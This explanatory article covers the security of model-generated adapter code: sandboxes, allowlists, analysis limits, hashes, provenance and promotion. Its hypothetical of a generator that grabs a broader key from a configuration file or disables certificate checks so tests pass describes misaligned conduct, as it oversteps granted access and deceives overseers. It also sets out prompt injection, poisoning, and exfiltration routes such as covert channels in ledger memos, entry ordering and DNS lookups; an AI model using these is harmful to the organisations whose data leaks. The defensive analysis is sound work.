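# Security of model-generated adapter code: risks, restricted workspaces, dependency allowlists and promotion to production

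## What adapter code is and how a generated adapter reaches production

An adapter is code that connects two systems that were not designed to work together. It translates calls and data from the form one system uses into the form the other accepts, such as by converting date formats, customer numbers or error messages. Programmers used to write this code by hand, but language models now write much of it, often with the ability to install software packages and run the result. An adapter usually holds credentials for the systems it connects, so a faulty or malicious one can leak data, reach systems unrelated to its job, or do things its reviewers never saw.

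Organisations have six main controls against this. They can confine the writing and testing of the code to restricted, short-lived environments, limit the packages it may use, analyse it without running it, fix its identity with a hash, record its origin, and hold it back until a person approves it.

### Three forms of adapter

A connector joins two business systems, such as an order system and a warehouse system. *Channel Adapter*, a pattern in the Enterprise Integration Patterns catalogue, describes a connector for applications that exchange messages over a shared channel. The adapter reads from an application and publishes messages, and it also receives messages and triggers functions inside the application. It can attach to the application's programming interface or directly to its data. This choice affects security because a connector with a database login may bypass the checks that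 the application's interface would apply.

An API client is narrower. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that a system offers to other programs. On the web, each operation has an address, called an endpoint. The client wraps endpoints in functions. To create an invoice, for example, a programmer calls one function, and the client sends the request with the right fields and key.

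A tool wrapper offers a system's operations to an AI agent, which is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how applications expose such tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* puts downloads of the protocol's software kits above 400 million a month, though automated builds inflate such counts. In *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) describe a design they trace to the classic adapter of object-oriented programming. The design wraps an awkward API, accepts dates and names in ordinary language, replaces identifiers with readable names and turns error codes into plain English.

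Most MCP servers in the largest comparison do less than that. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined official servers from vendors that also publish a REST API, the common kind that programs call by sending ordinary web requests to endpoints. It found that 88.6% of the servers called the vendor's API for some or all of their tools. Among the 87 that did so for all of them, 92% added nothing beyond routine access. GitHub's server, for example, has a search tool that takes the same parameters as GitHub's own search endpoint and passes them on. The sample left out vendors without a REST API, so the 88.6% is weak evidence about MCP servers in general, but the results do show how little a typical wrapper adds to the web service it calls.

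### Why adapters carry more risk than their size suggests

An adapter needs a credential (a password, key or token that proves to a system who is calling) for each of the two systems it connects. It handles data from both, and it cannot work without egress, the network traffic that leaves a workspace or a running adapter. A function that sorts a list can be wrong, but it holds no credentials and has no reason to open a network connection. An adapter has from the start what exfiltration (moving data to a place where the rules forbid it) requires, which is data worth stealing and a network connection to send it over.

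Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, make this argument about a related kind of program, the software that runs an AI agent on a user's own machine. They look for ordinary faults, such as an unchecked file path or a late permission check, which are serious because of the authority the code has. Wherever outside data enters, they ask what an attacker controls, which privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. These questions also apply quite well to adapters. For example, if a billing service returns a link to each invoice PDF, and the adapter sends its key to whatever address the link gives, anyone who can edit the link can have the key sent to their own server.

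Mastouri and colleagues found that 42 of the 87 servers used an API key and another 15 used a bearer token. Anyone who holds one of these secrets can generally use it. Servers expose a median of only 19% of the operations in the vendor's API and tend to omit destructive and administrative ones, but the key may still grant access to the operations they leave out.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined permissions of every tool the agent has loaded. Permissions also build up over time, because developers add them for new features and do not remove them when the features go. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports 150 confirmed instances of MCP servers reaching files beyond what their task needed. In 136 of them, the server's response contained a secret that the researchers had planted. The paper's count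 gives no rate, and it depends on a boundary that the researchers inferred for each server. If the boundary were written down in advance, an examiner would not have to guess it.

### An invoice adapter and its written permissions

Take an adapter that reads invoices from a billing service and posts them to a ledger, a company's accounting record. Before anyone generates code, the person who asks for the adapter writes down what it may use:

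- one address at the billing service, for reading
- one address at the ledger, for writing
- two named packages
- one credential for each side

Each line works as an allowlist, so anything not listed is refused. A third address or package is therefore a violation, and an examiner can recognize it without working out what the code was meant to do.

An adapter can stay within its listed permissions and still post every invoice twice, or copy customers' bank details into a ledger field that the whole accounts department can read. A dependency is a software package that the adapter needs, and a transitive dependency is one that another dependency needs. Two packages may bring in a dozen more, so the requester also has to decide whether the permission covers those.

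### The path from request to production

A generated adapter starts as a request, in which a person describes the adapter and attaches documents such as the two services' API descriptions. There is no adapter code yet that could reach anything, but the documents will influence the generator, which is the model together with the software that runs it. Provenance, the record of where an artifact came from (its source, its inputs and the system that built it), has to start with the request, because the request, the document versions and the model's name can't be reliably reconstructed later if nobody saves them now.

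The adapter is generated in a workspace, an isolated environment for writing and testing it. The organisation destroys an ephemeral workspace after each job. Isolation matters at this stage because generators can run code as well as write it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that configure environments, run programs, diagnose their own errors and revise the code, while developers judge the outcome without reading the code line by line. The code can therefore reach every file, key and network address accessible from the workspace. For the invoice adapter, the restricted workspace should contain neither of the two real credentials.

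Generators differ in how much they let the model decide. *CCR* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns OpenAPI documents, which are machine-readable descriptions of an API, into connectors for automated security work. Conventional code extracts the addresses and assigns identifiers. The model chooses names, the type of authentication and the placement of headers (the fields that accompany a web request and often carry the key). If validation fails, the pipeline returns the errors to the model for up to two rounds, then flags the endpoint for manual review. AutoMCP, built by Mastouri and colleagues, writes the server code by fixed rules. It uses a model to correct authentication, base addresses and required headers in faulty API descriptions, and to sort the API's operations into categories for filtering and grouping the tools. In both designs the model does a modest share of the work, but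 that share includes the part that governs how the adapter uses its credentials.

The next step is installing dependencies. Some package systems let a package run its own scripts during installation, so third-party code may run in the workspace before the adapter does, with the same access as everything else there. The control at this stage is the dependency allowlist. Organisations can enforce it through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores packages from public registries so that workspaces need not contact the registries themselves. A lock file records the exact version of every dependency and often its hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change.

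Testing can begin with static analysis, the examination of code without running it, which may reveal an address or package outside the adapter's permissions. The adapter can then run against test copies of the billing service and the ledger, using throwaway credentials, so that it can't reach real invoices. The workspace's egress rules can allow connections to those two copies and block all others. Passing a test is weak evidence about any behavior the test didn't check. Mastouri and colleagues counted a generated tool as working if it loaded, received a successful response from the vendor's API and produced the intended effect. By that measure, 76% of the sampled tools worked at first, and 94.2% worked after automated repair of the API descriptions. The measure is sensible for function, but an adapter that posted the invoice correctly and also sent a copy to an unauthorized recipient would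 still count as working.

After the tests, the organisation destroys the workspace and moves the adapter into quarantine, where people and tools can examine it but production systems cannot use it, so it does not reach live data. Its hash identifies the exact version under examination. The provenance record accompanies the adapter, possibly with attestations, which are signed statements about an artifact's provenance, test results or other properties.

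Promotion is the recorded decision that moves an artifact from quarantine to production. A person compares the code and its records with the written permissions and approves one particular hash. The invoice adapter has no real credentials until this approval releases them.

In production the adapter reaches live billing data and the live ledger. The workspace's limits no longer apply there, so someone must impose the two-address rule again on the production network and issue keys that allow only reading invoices and posting entries. Deployment software can recompute the hash and refuse a file that differs from the approved one. For MCP servers, someone must also decide who may call them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) counted 7,973 live remote servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Some of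 those the researchers examined were test or demonstration deployments, so the share overstates the danger, but one exposed real sensitive information.

### Tools that an agent writes and runs within one task

That path assumes that a generator writes an adapter once and people review it before use. But agents also write small tools for themselves mid-task and run them immediately. Request, generation, installation and use then happen in a single session, with whatever access the agent already has, and nobody quarantines or promotes the tool. The only remaining controls are those that work without a person, chiefly the workspace limits and the package allowlist.

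The distinction is less clear when the agent keeps the tool. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues for generated adapters, partly because reusing them makes the approach cheap to scale. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what can go wrong with reuse by giving agents pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive, and the agent might write and save a tool to do it. The second was to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path crafted to escape the target folder. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

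The researchers built each of the 25 cases around a known type of vulnerability and used a model as the judge, so the 65.5% figure does not estimate how often everyday tools fail. Newer models may also do better. Slightly more than half of the unsafe outcomes came from a flawed tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, a mistake that reviewing the tool's code alone would have missed.

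### Four sources of harm

Models can write unsafe adapter code even when no attacker is involved. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, had several open-source models write code that calls web APIs, and the models invented endpoints and misused arguments. A request to an invented path at the right service usually just fails, but if the model invents a domain name, the request and its key go to whoever owns that name. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) found that giving models the API's documentation improved complete calls but reduced correctness when the prompt already supplied the endpoint, because it encouraged them to add unnecessary parameters. In the invoice adapter, such a parameter might request customers' bank details along with the totals. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks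 of AI-Generated Code*, found bugs in almost half of the snippets that five models wrote, but they chose prompts likely to provoke bugs, and those models are now old.

Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. During generation, it can appear in a page of API documentation or a sample invoice. In production, the risk depends on the type of adapter. A plain invoice connector contains no model, so it passes a hostile sentence in a comment field to the ledger as ordinary data. If an MCP server exposes the same billing service, the comment reaches an agent that may follow it. Rodrigues and Vas list returning unsanitised user content among the recurring mistakes in MCP servers, and they recommend a layer that strips or escapes injected text. Such a filter is hard to make complete, because an instruction in ordinary prose contains no special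 characters to detect.

A compromised dependency can make an adapter unsafe even if the model's own code is faultless. An attacker may have altered a widely trusted package, or planted malicious code in a project that an agent finds and adopts. Shao and colleagues simulated the second case by hiding 371 samples of malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects and asking agents to wrap the projects as tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When it was explicitly told to assess safety first, its refusal rate rose to 69%.

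The remaining source is the model itself, if someone has poisoned it or if it pursues its task by forbidden means. Poisoning a model means tampering with it, for instance through its training data, so that it writes harmful code under conditions the attacker chose. A model can use forbidden means without an attacker's involvement. Suppose the ledger's test copy rejects the invoice adapter's entries because the test key lacks a permission. A generator told to make the tests pass might find a key with broader permissions in a configuration file and use it. The tests would then pass, but the adapter would depend on a credential that nobody granted it.

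## What isolation, code analysis, hashes and signatures can prove

Better engineering can fix some failures of these controls, but others would remain even in a perfect implementation. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits for programs in general between 1953 and 1984, and the limits apply to generated adapters with little change.

### Confining a program that handles secrets

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program can harm the customer by giving wrong results, which leaves evidence. It can also leak the data to the program's owner, generally without any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. With a generated adapter, the organisation is in the customer's position, and the owner's role is played by whoever planted hostile text in the documentation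 or hostile code in a dependency.

A program that keeps nothing between runs and calls no other program cannot leak data. This is the strongest guarantee isolation can provide, and an ephemeral workspace with no network comes fairly close to it, because destroying the workspace removes whatever the program stored. Lampson considered total isolation "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. An adapter in production cannot be totally isolated, because its job is to connect to other systems. Secrets can also leave the workspace in the finished adapter, because a generator that found one could write it into the code as a constant. It is therefore safer to keep secrets out of the workspace than to rely on its isolation.

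Lampson sorted leaks by the route they take. Some use storage, such as a file that the program's owner reads later. Others use a legitimate channel that the program needs for its work. In his example, the program must send its owner a bill and can encode confidential data in the amount. The rest use covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. A technical bulletin from Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, describes a covert channel built on a shared table. One process fills the table or leaves room in it, and another process, which has no right to the data, receives one bit each time it checks whether the table is full.

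The ledger entry is the invoice adapter's equivalent of the bill. Suppose each entry has a free-text memo field. A 128-bit secret key fits into 22 characters from a 64-character alphabet, so one memo can hold the entire key, and anyone who can read the ledger, such as an outside bookkeeper, can collect it. Without the memo field, the adapter can still leak the key through the order in which it posts entries, because 35 invoices have enough possible orders to encode 128 bits for a reader who knows the normal order. In both cases all the traffic goes to the approved address, so an egress rule that checks only addresses allows it.

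Lampson's remedy is masking, in which the caller decides everything the confined program puts into such a channel. The customer computes the bill, and the service may refuse the job if the amount is wrong. For the invoice adapter, trusted code outside the adapter could sort the entries, fill in the memo from the invoice number and check each amount against the billing service's record. But that code would then be doing much of the adapter's work. An easier option is to accept some leakage and cap its rate. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) takes the same view of modern agents, holding that any claim about a covert channel must quantify its capacity. By that standard, "the workspace prevents exfiltration" is too vague to evaluate, and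 a testable claim would give a limit, such as "at most 20 bits per invoice".

Even a leak of a few bits may do serious harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a sender able to reason about the data will use those bits for the most damaging fact, such as whether a customer is likely to default on a loan, which takes only one bit. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment, but the attack doesn't require a sophisticated adapter, because an attacker who writes the sending code can choose the fact in advance.

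When a confined program calls another program, Lampson's rule is that the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. For example, if a package proxy forwards requests for unknown packages to a public registry, code in the workspace can request a package whose name contains stolen data, and the proxy will send that name outside. Refusing any name that is not on the allowlist closes this route. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list contains only the examples he could think of.

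### Allowlists of destinations and capabilities

An allowlist of destinations, enforced outside the adapter, supports only the claim that connections to other addresses fail. It doesn't show what the adapter does at a permitted address, which records it acts on, or whose account it uses. If the permitted address is a file-storage service, an attacker can open an account there and have the adapter upload data with the attacker's own key. Data can leave through reputable services too. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the researcher Rehberger exfiltrated user data through Anthropic's Files API. The paper also objects that such rules check each step separately, so an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another.

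A capability is a reference that identifies an object and grants a specific kind of access to it. A program cannot forge a capability and must receive it from someone who already holds it. The classic argument for capabilities comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a timesharing company. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. A name carries no permission, so the compiler opened the file with its own, broader permissions, and a user could name a file that only the compiler had the right to change. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Confused Deputy* slides describe a remedy in which a launcher opens the debugging file and hands the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never has to open a file using a name someone else supplied.

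An adapter that sends its key to whatever address an invoice link contains makes the same mistake as the compiler. With capabilities, the adapter would receive an operation such as "fetch the PDF of this invoice from the billing service" and could not open a new connection to an address it read in text.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that capabilities are more than another way of writing down access lists and that they can confine a program, both of which some computer scientists have denied. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities differ fundamentally. The difference matters most for adapters that take addresses or file names from outside data. It matters less for the ledger leak, because permission to post an entry includes permission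 to choose what the entry contains. A capability that accepts only an invoice number and an amount, for instance, can narrow the leak, but the adapter can still pass information through the order and timing of its calls.

### Rice's theorem and the choice of errors

No tool can correctly determine, for every adapter, whether it will ever send data to a third address. For any program, one can write an adapter that first runs that program with no network access and then, if it finishes, sends an invoice to a third address. This adapter leaks data exactly if the program finishes. A tool that judged every adapter correctly would therefore also determine, for every program, whether it finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

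Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied programs that list sets of numbers. He proved that if some such sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has the property. This means that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem applies only to what a program does, so a tool can still easily check whether the word "password" appears in the code. Rice also noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". It may be simple to determine what a 60-line adapter with two fixed addresses does, so analysis is still worth trying.

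A tool for arbitrary programs therefore has to make mistakes, or sometimes give no answer. Course slides from the University of Washington give the standard terms: a tool is sound if it never misses a violation, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. The price of either guarantee is the other kind of error, so a sound tool flags some good programs and a complete tool misses some bad ones. Suppose the invoice adapter builds an address from a fixed beginning and a value in a configuration file. If a tool can't work out the value, it has to flag the adapter to be sound, or let it through to be complete. Many practical tools are neither, so they miss some violations and raise some false alarms.

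Sound analysis can burden reviewers with false alarms, even though soundness seems the obvious choice for security. A commentary in Communications of the ACM gives the example of an analysis that returns 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are real bugs, and remarks that it may not be useful in practice. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms is likely to dismiss a warning about a real bug.

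Code analysis tools work better with a definite statement to check. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares discovering true statements about a program with checking statements that someone supplies. A version of Rice's theorem limits both, but discovery is harder. Unlike an instruction to "find anything dangerous", the invoice adapter's written permissions supply a statement to check, namely that the adapter contacts only these two addresses.

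### Languages that leave less to decide

The surest way to avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem is to stop accepting arbitrary programs. If the adapter's language has only two operations that touch the outside world, one to read an invoice and one to post an entry, the tool only has to confirm that the code uses no others, rather than predict whether it will contact a third address. This works only if the language has no way to bypass the two operations. Ordinary Python has several, because a program can assemble a function's name from pieces of text while it runs, or load more code. Guaranteeing that programs finish does not by itself make their behaviour decidable, because, as Rice pointed out, his result still holds for a class of simple functions that always finish.

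Odersky and colleagues built a system of this kind for code that agents write. It uses a subset of the language Scala 3 in which the compiler tracks the capabilities each piece of code can use, and it forbids features that would break this tracking. Agent code receives secret files in a sealed container and can transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, so those functions can't write a file or open a connection. The compiler rejects any other use of the contents before the code runs. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same mechanism to generated snippets, so code without a network capability in scope cannot send what it has read, even if an injected instruction calls for it.

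The researchers tested their system on a project with a directory of secrets, using 120 trials that combined an ordinary task with a prompt injection and 11 that used a request that was malicious from the start. With the containers on, no secret reached the output of either model in any of the 131 trials. With them off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked none in 91.6%. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests. The result with containers would be modest evidence alone, but it supports an argument about the language, mainly by checking that the implementation matches that argument.

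Such a compiler also rejects some harmless code, as Rice's theorem suggests. This matters less with a generator than with a human programmer, because the generator can use the error message to try again. In customer-service tasks, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the type of task, and the agents solved slightly more tasks than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software repairs, they solved slightly fewer, 41.7% compared with 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

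The guarantee depends on the compiler, the runtime and the library of permitted operations being correct. It does not cover leaks through timing or through whether a program finishes. If the code may start outside programs, the protection is only as strong as the list of permitted commands. The network capability is a list of permitted hosts, so an ordinary allowlist would protect data outside the sealed containers about as well.

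Code analysis can't fully determine how an adapter for an AI agent will behave, even in a restricted language, because part of that behaviour depends on prose instructions. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail tool whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. A harmless version and a malicious version use identical code, but the first tells the model to use a fixed template and the second tells it to copy a password into the message. The paper proves that if a review's evidence looks the same for a safe version and a leaking one, the review can't justify removing the run-time check on what the tool sends. This result doesn't apply to reviews that can tell the two versions apart.

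Their own system checks each call just before it runs, when the actual text and recipient are available, against permissions derived from the user's request. An attacker searched for attacks on 30 targets outside those permissions and succeeded on 21 without the defence and none with it. Zero successes on 30 targets is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The version they tested was also less strict than the one their security proofs fully cover.

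### Identity and approval

Two files with different cryptographic hashes are different, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, provided that nobody knows how to construct different files that share a hash. Methods for doing this exist for older hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, so an attacker who controls the generator could prepare a harmless adapter for review and a harmful one with the same hash for production. Current functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

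A matching hash does not show that a file is safe. If an invoice adapter copies bank details to the wrong field, the hash of that faulty adapter will still match, and a lock file can pin a malicious dependency just as it pins a good one. The hash also covers only the bytes it was computed from, so an adapter that downloads instructions when it starts, or reads an address from a separate configuration file, can change its behaviour while its hash stays the same. The comparison offers no protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the expected hash.

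A signer creates a digital signature from a file's hash using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the signer read the code or was authorized to use the key. If an automated build system signs everything it produces, its signature shows only that the file came from that system.

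The same holds for signed provenance and other attestations. Suppose a signed attestation records that a certain generator wrote the invoice adapter from version 3 of the API description, and that all tests passed. The signature identifies who made the record and protects it from later changes, but the tests may still have been poor. Provenance is most useful after something else has gone wrong. If version 3 turns out to contain a prompt injection, the company can use the provenance records to find every adapter generated from it.

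### Thompson's compiler

Reviewers usually read source code, the text that a programmer or a generator writes, but the machine runs what other programs produce from it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that the running program can contain a backdoor that its source code doesn't show. He altered a C compiler, which turns source code into a form the machine can run, so that it added a password known to him whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself. After he compiled the altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler, he could restore the original source.

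From then on, the compiler turned clean login source into a login program with a back door, and clean compiler source into another compiler with the same behavior. No source file contained a trace of either change. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hashes and signatures would not have exposed the tampering. Every copy of the bad compiler could match its published hash, and a vendor who compiled clean source with it would sign the result in good faith.

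Most organisations did not create their compiler, package installer or the system image in which their adapters run, and any of these could alter an adapter after its review. Thompson's paper demonstrates that a compiler can be made to do this, but not how common such attacks are. A partial remedy is to build the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler. This works only if the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same back door. A poisoned code generator is easier to catch than a poisoned compiler in one respect, because it writes source code, and the harmful part has to appear there or in something the code loads.

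### How much two controls catch together

The same condition decides how much any pair of controls achieves. Suppose, for illustration, that static analysis and human review each miss 10% of bad adapters. Out of 1,000 bad adapters, static analysis lets 100 through. If the reviewer's failures are independent of the tool's, the reviewer misses 10 of those 100, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If the reviewer misses half of the 100, the combined rate is 5%, and if the reviewer misses all of them, it is still 10%. Calculating the combined rate therefore requires the reviewer's miss rate on bad adapters that have already passed the tool, which can't be worked out from the reviewer's overall miss rate.

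Different checks are likely to miss some of the same faults. A subtle fault is hard for both a tool and a person to find. A reviewer who sees a clean report from the tool may read less carefully, and a model that reviews code may miss the same faults as the model that wrote it. Controls that work on different principles are more promising. For example, an egress rule can stop a connection that static analysis missed because the code was disguised. But the leak through the order of ledger entries passes the egress rule, and it will probably pass static analysis too, because it uses only permitted calls. Hashes and signatures don't belong in the multiplication, because an adapter that was bad when someone approved it passes them every time.

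The combined 1% figure is an average over some collection of bad adapters, so it can understate the risk from an attacker who tests variants against the same tools to find ones that pass. Even an unskilled attacker who submits 100 bad adapters, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Adding layers also increases false alarms. If two controls each wrongly reject 5% of good adapters and their errors are independent, together they reject almost 10%.

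## Experiments on data leaks and excess network access in generated code

### Routes by which data leaves the invoice adapter

The invoice adapter can leak data through ordinary code, without a covert channel. The simplest way is to include extra fields in the entries it sends to the approved ledger. The billing service may answer a request for one invoice with the whole customer record, including bank details. Forwarding that record takes less code than picking out four fields, and the transfer works as long as the ledger stores or ignores the extra fields. The line "one address at the ledger, for writing" doesn't show this leak. The requester needs to add a line listing the fields the adapter may send, such as invoice number, date, amount and customer number. A reviewer can then compare that line with an entry captured on the test ledger.

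Secrets also end up in logs and error reports. When a request fails, an adapter often logs the whole request, including the key, to help someone find the fault. Some error-reporting services also collect the values of variables at the moment of failure. If such a service is outside the company, sending data to it means contacting a third address, which violates the existing permissions. Writing to a log file on the same machine doesn't violate them, so the requester should add a line on what the adapter may log, such as the invoice number and an error code.

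In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, selected 3,156 whose text or code handled credentials suspiciously, and ran those in a sandbox containing uniquely marked fake credentials. After a manual review, they counted 520 skills that leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose. The most common fault was exposing credentials through console logs, debug output or API responses, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 faults (73.5%) in the careless group.

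Printed output is riskier in a tool wrapper than in a plain connector, because the software that runs an agent captures what a tool prints and adds it to the model's input. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access tokens, and anyone with access to the agent could then ask for them. Most of the leaks in the study went no further than the program's own output, and only 68 of the 520 skills actively sent credentials to an attacker's server. Whether an outsider would have seen the leaked output depends on who can read the logs and the conversation.

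Chen and colleagues also found credentials written directly into the files of 107 skills. In 72% of these cases, the project's change history mentioned an AI coding assistant, which would be unremarkable if assistants helped with most skills on the marketplace. Deleting a credential from the code did not end the exposure, because more than 50 independent copies of the projects still contained deleted credentials. The owner also has to revoke the key. Hard-coded secrets are common well beyond agent skills. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a count by GitGuardian, a vendor of secret-detection tools, of 23.8 million in public GitHub commits made during 2024.

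A permitted package can also leak data through telemetry, the usage information a program reports to its maker. This may be only a version number, or it may include an error message with a customer's name in it. The line "two named packages" permits the package but doesn't cover its traffic. The address lines expose the telemetry because the maker's server is a third address. A short test can miss telemetry sent once a day or only after a crash, which is another reason to keep the two-address rule in production.

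Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before any connection, but they can leak data even when a firewall blocks the connection that follows. To find a server's numeric address, a computer queries the domain name system, which may forward the query to a name server that belongs to the domain's owner. If code puts stolen text into the name it looks up, that owner receives the text. If lookups are recorded, a reviewer can treat a lookup of any name other than the two permitted ones as a breach of the address lines. A safer arrangement is a lookup server that answers only for those two names and forwards no other queries.

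Finally, the adapter may take a destination from untrusted input. For example, a link in an invoice could make the adapter send its key to a stranger's server. This is called server-side request forgery, because an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them. The outsider can also direct the request to systems inside the company's network that only the adapter can reach. A reviewer can find the fault by asking where each address in the code comes from and comparing the answers with "one address at the billing service."

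Code that checks addresses can still be unsafe. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a function to test whether a link belonged to a permitted domain, but the function checked only the end of the host name. An outsider can register a longer name with the same ending and pass the test. The agent later reused the function to decide which links to trust.

### How an adapter widens its access

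Some faults leak no data themselves but give the adapter more access than it needs, which makes any later mistake or attack worse. For example, a wildcard destination permits every name under a domain, which is convenient when a service uses several addresses. Some cloud platforms give each customer a name under a shared domain, so a wildcard for that domain also lets the adapter connect to an attacker who rents space there.

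A redirect is a server's reply that sends the client to another address. Many web libraries follow redirects automatically, so an adapter that checks only the first address can connect to one that nobody approved. Some libraries drop the standard authorization header when the host changes but keep custom headers. Some services expect the API key in a custom header, so these libraries can leak the key to the new host.

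Certificates let an adapter verify that a server holds the name it claims. Test servers often lack a valid certificate, and switching the check off is a quick way to make a failing test pass. If that setting reaches production, anyone who can intercept the traffic can pose as the ledger and collect the key. Text that a generator reads might also lead it to switch the check off. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, designed attacks of this type against methods meant to make generated code secure. One attack adds comments such as "skip certificate verification" to code the model has to repair.

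Some adapters, such as an MCP server or a connector that the billing service notifies of new invoices, wait for messages. They can accept connections only from the same machine, or from any network that can reach them. The broader setting is more convenient, especially in a container, but it is dangerous if the adapter doesn't check who is calling. Excess rights on a credential are harder to spot than an open service, because the code looks the same whichever key it uses.

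| Change | Line in the written permissions that exposes it | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wildcard destination | "One address" on each side, because a pattern that matches many names is more than one address | Code, configuration and egress rules |
| Followed redirects | "One address" on each side, because the second address is not on the list | Settings of the web library, and a test with a server that redirects |
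| Certificate checks switched off | "One address at the ledger", because the adapter can no longer tell whether it has reached that address | Connection settings, including those for tests |
| Service open to all addresses | No line permits incoming connections, so the allowlist refuses them | Ports on which the adapter listens in the workspace |
| Credential with excess rights | "For reading" at the billing service and "for writing" at the ledger | The key's settings at each service |

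If an adapter must accept incoming connections, it needs a line that names who may call it. For the ledger key, "for posting new entries" is better than "for writing", which would permit a key that can delete old entries.

### Agents that wrote and reused their own tools

Shao and colleagues studied how such faults pass from one task to the next when an agent reuses tools it wrote itself. In their agent, a planner split each task into steps, and an executor wrote and ran Python code for each step. The executor could save a function as a tool and reuse it in later tasks. Its instructions included promises of a reward for helpful tools and a million dollars for a correct answer, but nothing about security.

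Each of the 25 pairs of similar tasks consisted of a harmless task followed by a sensitive one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the second task had ended unsafely, using examples of vulnerable code for comparison, and traced the cause to either the saved tool or the way the agent had used it.

| Model | Second tasks that ended unsafely | Because of a flawed tool | Because of unsafe use of a sound tool |
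| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |

The average of 65.5% means that 131 of the 200 second tasks had unsafe outcomes. The paper's introduction gives a rate of "over 76%", but that is roughly the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models. Each case counts for four percentage points, so the best and worst models differ by only five cases, which is too few to rank them. The best model was also the judge, which is a further concern.

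A few hand-made cases resemble what could go wrong in a company. In one, an agent built on GPT-4.1 wrote a tool that anonymised customer data by removing columns such as name and phone number. It then reused the tool on medical records, where it left the postal code, age and department in place, and these together may identify a patient. A list of fields to remove misses any field that nobody thought of, which is a good reason for the invoice adapter's permissions to list the fields it may send instead. In another case, the agent chose to update a single settings file in production with a tool that made two folders identical. The tool would have deleted every other settings file in the folder.

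For the experiment on outside code, the researchers had a model rewrite project files so that the malicious parts seemed to belong to the original. Each model under test received a whole altered project as one long text and was asked to wrap it as an MCP tool. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one of 371 samples (0.27%). The refusal rates for the other four models were 2.16% for GPT-4o mini, 2.70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.85% for Qwen2.5 72B and 7.28% for Qwen3 235B.

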